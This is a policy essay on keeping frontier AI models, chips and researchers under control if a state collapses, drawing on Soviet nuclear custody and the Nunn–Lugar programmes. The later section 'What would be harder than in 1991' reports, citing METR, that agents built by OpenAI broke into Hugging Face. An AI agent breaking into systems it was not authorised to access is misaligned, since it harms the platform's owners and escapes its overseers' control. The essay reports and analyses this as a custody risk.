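The Chinese government has begun to treat some AI staff much as the Soviet government treated its weapons scientists. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state companies, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

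In September Bloomberg reported that the limits now covered the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), also for Newtalk, adds that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted specialist's family was covered. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but the limits they described resemble the travel rules for families in the Soviet closed cities.

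New exit rules took effect on 15 September. According to 黃, they let officials stop citizens from leaving who have broken technology export rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. 吳's summary is broader and omits the condition that the person has broken a rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the government could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

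A foreign company can also hire a whole team at once by buying its employer. The American company Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, but Beijing made it undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, says the sale had increased officials' fear of losing talent. It also repeats Bloomberg's warning that ambitious specialists may now leave early in their careers, before the limits apply to them.

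These limits would weaken if the state broke down, because border guards and officials have to enforce them. Researchers would not necessarily leave in large numbers, since relatively few Soviet researchers emigrated once their own controls loosened. But AI researchers have better offers abroad, so more of them might go.

### The two workforces compared

| | Soviet weapons scientists in the early 1990s | Leading AI researchers in 2026 |
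|---|---|---|
| Pay and outside options | Often under $50 a month; most who changed profession became traders or handymen | High pay, with rival employers in several countries |
| Secrecy | State secrets, often in closed cities | Company secrets alongside much published work |
| Employer | The state | Mostly private companies and universities |
| Dependence on a team | High, with the work split among many specialists | High for large training runs, though AI now does part of the work |
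| Legality of moving | The state could bar people who knew secrets from leaving for five years or more | Generally legal in the United States; some in China need approval |

The difference in employers affects all the other differences. When the Soviet state ran out of money, a weapons designer in Arzamas-16 lost income and had no other laboratory in town to join. An AI researcher whose company fails can often join a competitor in the same city. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that forbid this. Employees must still keep their old employer's secrets, but that duty is hard to enforce without working courts.

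AI researchers also do less of their work in secret than Soviet weapons designers did. A Soviet designer might have had no published work to show a foreign employer, while many AI researchers have public records of their work that recruiters can read from anywhere. This helps AI researchers find legitimate jobs abroad, but it also helps hostile governments decide whom to approach.

### What could replace hardship

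Poverty is therefore unlikely to drive many leading AI researchers abroad while other companies are hiring. For many to leave, they would have to lose their safety, their freedom to work or most of their employers at once.

**Persecution** has had only modest effects so far. From 2018, Chinese researchers in America faced visa delays, accusations of spying and talk of a complete ban on Chinese students. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the US government. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study stayed. Pressure at that level seems to have deterred newcomers more than it drove out established researchers, though mass arrests or deportations could have a much larger effect.

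**Nationalisation** could push people out even if the government meant to keep them. A state that took over an AI company might require security clearances that foreign staff might not get. In the 2019 sample, 69 percent of researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree abroad. Many have probably become citizens since, so the share who are still foreign nationals is smaller, but a strict rule could still remove a good part of a research team in a few weeks.

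War would give people a reason to flee and the government a reason to stop them. Sanctions could be worse for custody, because they might make it illegal for Western companies to hire researchers from the failing state. Those researchers would then have to choose among employers in countries that ignored the sanctions. The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv were meant to prevent an outcome much like this.

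A **funding collapse** would come closest to the Soviet case. Fortune reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. If the American funding collapsed, companies would cut jobs at the same time, and no other country's industry is an obvious replacement. Many researchers would probably leave the field, as most Soviet scientists who quit their laboratories did. A few with valuable secrets might try to sell them instead.

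### When AI does the research

Soviet weapons scientists had no machines that could do their jobs. AI researchers increasingly do. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. The tasks are grouped by how long they would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
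|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the figures don't show how much the agents themselves improved. The success rate was 79 percent for watching training runs for problems but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Agents already do a large amount of work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of the team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. At Anthropic, Claude models led 26 percent of AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad instruction under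 human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26 percent figure, so it should be treated as approximate.

#### Why people might matter less

If a model can do much of a researcher's job, someone who steals its weights also gets much of the researcher's skill. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap in performance between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

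People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, the result weakens one of the main limits on what a thief could do. A country that recruited one Soviet specialist still lacked the colleagues who knew the other steps, but a group with a stolen model and enough chips could fill some of those gaps by running many copies of it. On this argument, a government should worry less about researchers leaving the country and more about someone stealing the weights.

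#### Why a few people might matter more

The agents still need someone to choose good problems and notice bad results. Suppose a project has five tasks in a row, each with OpenAI's 46 percent success rate. If success on one task did not affect the next, an agent would finish all five unaided about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵). Agents can try again, but someone has to recognise that the first attempt failed.

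OpenAI's researchers complained that the agents had poor research judgment. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, they said people had come up with them. If agents kept relying on people for ideas, each person who could set a good direction would control far more work than before. Anthropic thinks that a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more. A small group that left with a copy of a strong model could then do the work of an entire laboratory.

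The human advantage may be temporary. The same OpenAI staff said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model of November 2025 suggested a better next step 51 percent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The test shows improvement, but because of how the moments were chosen, it does not show that Claude has better judgment overall.

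Both arguments are limited because AI research also needs chips. Redwood Research's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers' labour five times faster would roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. If Anthropic is right, extra skill adds little without more computing power, and a scattered team would be less dangerous than a diverted shipment of chips. Given the AI agents available in late 2026, losing an ordinary engineer probably matters less than it did two years ago, but losing one of the few people who choose the experiments probably matters more.

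### A grant scheme for AI researchers

If the grants to former Soviet scientists worked, they did so by adding a lot to very small incomes. George Soros's grants were worth ten months' pay to some scientists. For an AI researcher earning, for illustration, $500,000 a year, a grant worth ten months' pay would be about $417,000.

Researchers would also need computing power to keep working. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the illustrative salary. Supporting a group the size of DeepSeek's 356 authors would then cost:

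356 × ($500,000 + $600,000) = about $392 million a year

One year of this would cost more than all the project funding at the two science centres up to March 2001. Emergency grants could be smaller if they left out the computing power, but they would then pay researchers to wait, and some would soon leave.

Such a scheme would be most useful after a funding collapse, when people wanted to stay in research but nobody could pay them. It would do little for someone fleeing war or arrest, who would need a visa and a safe place to work. Keeping scientists at home, the aim in the Soviet case, would be a mistake for these people, because a researcher in a stable country is easier to supervise than one in a country without a working government.

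Funders would also be accused again of subsidising the danger. A grant that paid for chips and model access could help researchers build stronger AI where nobody was inspecting it. Paying for work on security and monitoring would reduce this problem and retain the people whose absence might do the most immediate harm.

Only 31 researchers are named on all seven of DeepSeek's papers, so the group with the broadest knowledge may be small enough to support cheaply. But finding the right people would be difficult. The Hoover researchers could not establish the background of 85 of the 356 authors, and engineers who control access to a model's weights may never have put their names on a paper, in which case only the company's staff records would identify them.

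## Where the nuclear comparison fails and which Nunn–Lugar methods could carry over

Finding the right engineers to support is only one obstacle to repeating the Nunn–Lugar programmes for AI. Several specialists also think nuclear comparisons mislead policymakers. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that people have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that nuclear weapons seem to have become the dominant comparison. In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the programme that built the first atomic bombs.

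### The critics

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". The bomb is the most important use of nuclear physics in world politics, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. AI has uses across the economy, and Horowitz and Kahn expect the most common to be in commerce or in military tasks such as helping commanders make decisions.

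They also doubt that anyone can control the supply of AI. They describe the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. For bombs, that is enriched uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is chips, but smugglers have evaded export controls, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

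Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other governments treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting lead, but they regard the concept as unproven.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) concentrates on who owns AI and how easily it can be copied. In 2023, companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Nuclear inspectors can watch for a country enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, since a power station needs neither. AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful use, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it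 from spreading.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that AI failures, like nuclear ones, could be catastrophic and irreversible. But he thinks AI spreads so cheaply and quickly that traditional treaties may be too slow to govern it.

### The replies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences but says the comparison is still useful. Researchers often use it to describe rivalry between states more precisely, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. They also use it to learn what will not work, and she argues that it is important to know when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

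One of her examples, the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, is directly relevant to custody. Ord found that Soviet spies had got secrets out of Los Alamos, which had strict security and a working government behind it. He concluded that an AI developer with equally good security would still have rivals close behind.

Hatz also reports an answer to the objection about copying. Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear arms treaties, argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips and if engineers developed the methods early. This is a fair reply where two working governments have agreed to inspections, but after a government has broken down, there may be nobody with the authority to let the inspectors in.

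Other defenders say an imperfect precedent can still be useful. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, cites Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. India and Pakistan used some of that technology in their weapons programmes, but Atoms for Peace also prepared the way for international inspections. The historian Niall Ferguson calls his own nuclear parallel "admittedly imperfect" but uses it in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) to argue for arms control between the United States and China.

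The critics mainly attack proposals for an IAEA for AI or a treaty to stop it from spreading. Some of their objections matter less for custody during a breakdown, which is a narrower problem. The powder that Smirnov stole was not a weapon either. Luch had used such uranium to develop reactors for satellites, but it was worth guarding because of what somebody could do with it.

The lack of a line between peaceful and harmful AI is a bigger problem, because AI has no equivalent of diluting weapons uranium into fuel. A developer can add safeguards to a model, but Klyman and Piliero note that further training removes them easily and cheaply. An owner who wants to be certain that nobody misuses the model has to delete it, and so loses its peaceful uses too.

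### What would be harder than in 1991

Model weights can be copied, so a government could hand them over and still have them, whereas Ukraine no longer had its warheads after sending them to Russia. A buyer could not tell whether the seller had kept a copy, and even an honest seller might not know whether a colleague had made one. A thief could also sell the same file to several customers. A government could still pay for a promise not to use or share a model, but it could not secure the model by buying it, as Washington secured Kazakhstan's uranium.

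When Russian inspectors finally reached the institute at Sukhumi, they learned that the uranium was gone. Inspectors who found model weights still on the disks of a data centre abandoned for five years would learn little about whether they had been stolen, since a thief could have copied them and left the originals in place. Access logs could reveal the copying, but the logs and the people able to interpret them might both disappear in a breakdown.

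An AI system may also act on its own, which uranium cannot do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes how agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The custodians of a capable model therefore have to restrain the model as well as the people around it. An unguarded Soviet storehouse was dangerous only if a thief came, but an unsupervised data centre could be dangerous without one, as long as it had electricity and a network connection.

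### What would be easier

AI models go out of date much faster than warheads or plutonium. Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the four years from August 1945 to August 1949 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. But he also cites Anthropic's estimate that open models, foreign programmes and others would match its Mythos model within 6 to 18 months, which is between an eighth and three-eighths of those four years.

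This shortens the custodian's job but does not make the model harmless. It would become less useful for hacking as companies fixed the flaws it could find, but if it could help someone design a pathogen, it might still be able to do so ten years later.

The need for hardware also gives some protection, mostly against large-scale use of a stolen model. The one-terabyte model discussed earlier would run on 16 H100 chips, which a small group could hide. A thousand separate copies would need 16,000 chips and, with cooling, about 22 megawatts of electricity. Engineers can reduce these numbers by running several tasks on each copy, but a group running a thousand AI workers would still be far more visible than one running a single chatbot.

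The clearest advantage over nuclear material is that a company can destroy its model weights almost at once, whereas Russia needed twenty years to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium. If the company stores the weights in encrypted form, it only has to erase the key, which is commonly 32 bytes long, even for a one-terabyte model. Without the key, every encrypted copy is unreadable, including any that thieves have already taken. Erasing the key doesn't help, however, if a thief has copied it too, or took the weights in the unencrypted form that chips need to run them.

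A switch for deleting the model would revive the old conflict between negative and positive control. If one frightened executive could use it, so could a saboteur, and a false alarm could destroy something that cost billions of dollars to make. A company would probably keep a spare key somewhere safe, perhaps in another country, and would then have to guard it. In August 1991, officers in Moscow spent three days unsure who was in charge of the country. Executives in a similar crisis would hesitate too, unless they had agreed beforehand who could give the order to delete the model and under what conditions.

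### Would the company outlast the state?

The Soviet warheads stayed under control mainly because the army's chain of command outlasted the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether an AI company's security staff would similarly keep working together if the company collapsed.

A company has some advantages over an army. It may have income, bank accounts and offices in several countries, and it could send its model weights abroad in a few hours. Unlike the missile troops in Ukraine, its guards would not need to decide which new state to be loyal to.

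But a company also depends on the law. Its directors control the guards because courts recognise the company's contracts and property, and banks carry out its payments. If the courts and banks stopped working, the chief executive and the head of security might give conflicting orders, and no judge could settle the dispute. Most of the company's customers might also stop paying if they lived in the same failing country.

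Gibbons already worries about how much depends on individual executives. She thinks the nuclear comparison is helpful here, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of AI companies have a similar responsibility in deciding when to release powerful models. In a breakdown the problem would be worse, because no government would be left to overrule the executives.

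If a company moved its weights abroad, it would also be choosing which government could regulate or seize them. In 1991 Washington and Moscow agreed that the warheads should go to Russia, and the other republics eventually accepted this, but no country is an obvious heir to another's AI models. No state with a leading AI company has ever broken down, so these arguments rest on reasoning about companies and armies in general.

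### Six methods and their conditions

The Nunn–Lugar programmes and the Soviet withdrawal that preceded them used six main methods. Each worked under conditions that AI meets only in part.

| Method | What made it work | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Early consolidation | One command held all the warheads, and both Moscow and Washington wanted them in Russia | Within one company, yes. Rival companies would not hand their weights to each other |
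| Inventories | Warheads had serial numbers, and operators could weigh uranium | Yes for chips. No for weights, which need records of access |
| Physical upgrades | The material stayed at known sites whose managers admitted the engineers | Partly. Fences protect chips, but weights also need limits on outgoing data |
| Purchase of material | The seller no longer had what it sold, and the buyer could use it as fuel | Yes for chips. No for weights |
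| Pay for scientists | Small grants were large compared with Russian salaries | Only after a collapse in funding, and at a much higher price |
| Direct contact between experts | Laboratories could sign their own contracts and had a technical problem in common | Possibly, if companies and governments allow it |

Consolidation looks the most promising, provided that companies do it early. The Soviet army began withdrawing tactical warheads from the most turbulent republics in 1990, while it still had the trains, troops and authority to do so. A company can store its model weights in fewer places and let fewer people access them while its government still works. This costs little compared with guarding many copies and requires no foreign help, but it cannot recover copies that are already outside the company's control.

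A foreign government could buy a data centre's chips and ship them out, much as American planes carried the uranium out of Kazakhstan. This may not achieve much, because the chips would lose most of their importance within a few years anyway. The purchase would mainly make sense if a dangerous group was about to use them, and even then, cutting off the group's electricity or spare parts might be cheaper.

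Physical upgrades may take too long to install once a crisis has begun. Even the quickest work at Russian sites took six to twelve months. New doors and cameras at a data centre would probably take no longer, but hardware that limits outgoing data has to fit the way a company runs its models. Engineers would need to install it before the crisis to avoid redesigning a data centre while the company was struggling to keep operating.

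### Sharing safety technology with a rival

American and Russian laboratory engineers achieved more in their first year of direct contracts than the two governments had managed under formal agreements. The United States had also shared nuclear safety technology during the Cold War, giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser quoted by Klyman and Piliero, wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety device that a country would want its competitors to use too.

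The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined cases in which the United States cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, the results depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. More complex technology required close technical cooperation as well as shared information, and this cooperation required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing its secrets.

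Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues agree that the early locks were easy to share because an American could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The later work in Russia also fits Ding's account, since cooperation suffered wherever Russian officials would not let the Americans see the buildings. These cases suggest that a rival could more easily describe a method for limiting outgoing data than help install it, though they are too few to establish a general rule.

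Bucknall and colleagues looked at four kinds of AI safety work that rivals might share. They judged verification and protocols easier to share than the other two.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn how a data centre protects itself |
| Protocols | Common standards for reporting incidents | A country shapes the standards to favour its own companies |
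| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | A rival uses them to build stronger AI, or plants a hidden way in |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous abilities | Tests involving weapons expose national secrets |

The most useful protocol for a possible breakdown would be a common standard for securing model weights. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could agree on general methods, and on ways for outsiders to confirm that a company uses them without seeing the weights. Each company's specific defences would remain secret. Countries similarly share encryption standards but build their own systems. A company could adopt such a standard years before a crisis, and no foreign engineer would have to enter its buildings.

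Scientists have cooperated more than governments. Since 2017, American researchers who publish on AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of a broader agreement on AI arms control.

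### Who would pay, and who would open the gates

The Nunn–Lugar programmes needed an American government willing to spend money on a former enemy and a Russian government willing to let Americans into its weapons sites. Both conditions held for about twenty years, and the work inside Russia stopped soon after the Russian government was no longer willing to give that access.

A government that offered to secure a rival's AI would be tempted to copy it. The Americans did not have this temptation in the 1990s, because they already had thousands of warheads and a few stolen Soviet ones would have added little to their power. A copy of a rival's best model could be very valuable, and a visiting engineer could take one unnoticed. An official who suspected foreign AI experts of wanting to copy the weights would have a much stronger case than Primakov had against the Americans in 1992.

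Public statements have not made trust easier. Ferguson quotes a White House document from March 2026 that calls for "global AI dominance", and a statement from that May in which Anthropic urged American policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A failing rival might see an offer to guard its models in much the same way.

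Reciprocal measures could reduce the suspicion. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs briefing *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* suggests that great powers start with steps that lower the risk for both sides. For example, two governments could each let the other's specialists visit one data centre that held no secret models. But reciprocity has failed before, including after the Russian visit to Pantex. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that growing rivalry is now eroding even the nuclear cooperation that nonproliferation efforts have long depended on.

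Foreign donors might be able to help without access to the weights. They could pay the guards, supply fuel for the generators, or buy equipment for local engineers to install. This would protect the company's secrets, but, as at Sarov, the donors could not check where the equipment went. If a private company held the weights, the donors would need its consent as well as the new government's.

Such negotiations could take longer than the danger lasts. The United States and Ukraine signed their first Nunn–Lugar agreements 22 months after the Soviet Union dissolved. That delay mattered less for warheads, which were still dangerous when the agreements took effect. Anthropic estimates that others would match a model like Mythos within 18 months. A government that wanted to stop anyone from gaining an advantage from a stolen copy would therefore need to have its agreements ready before the breakdown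 began.
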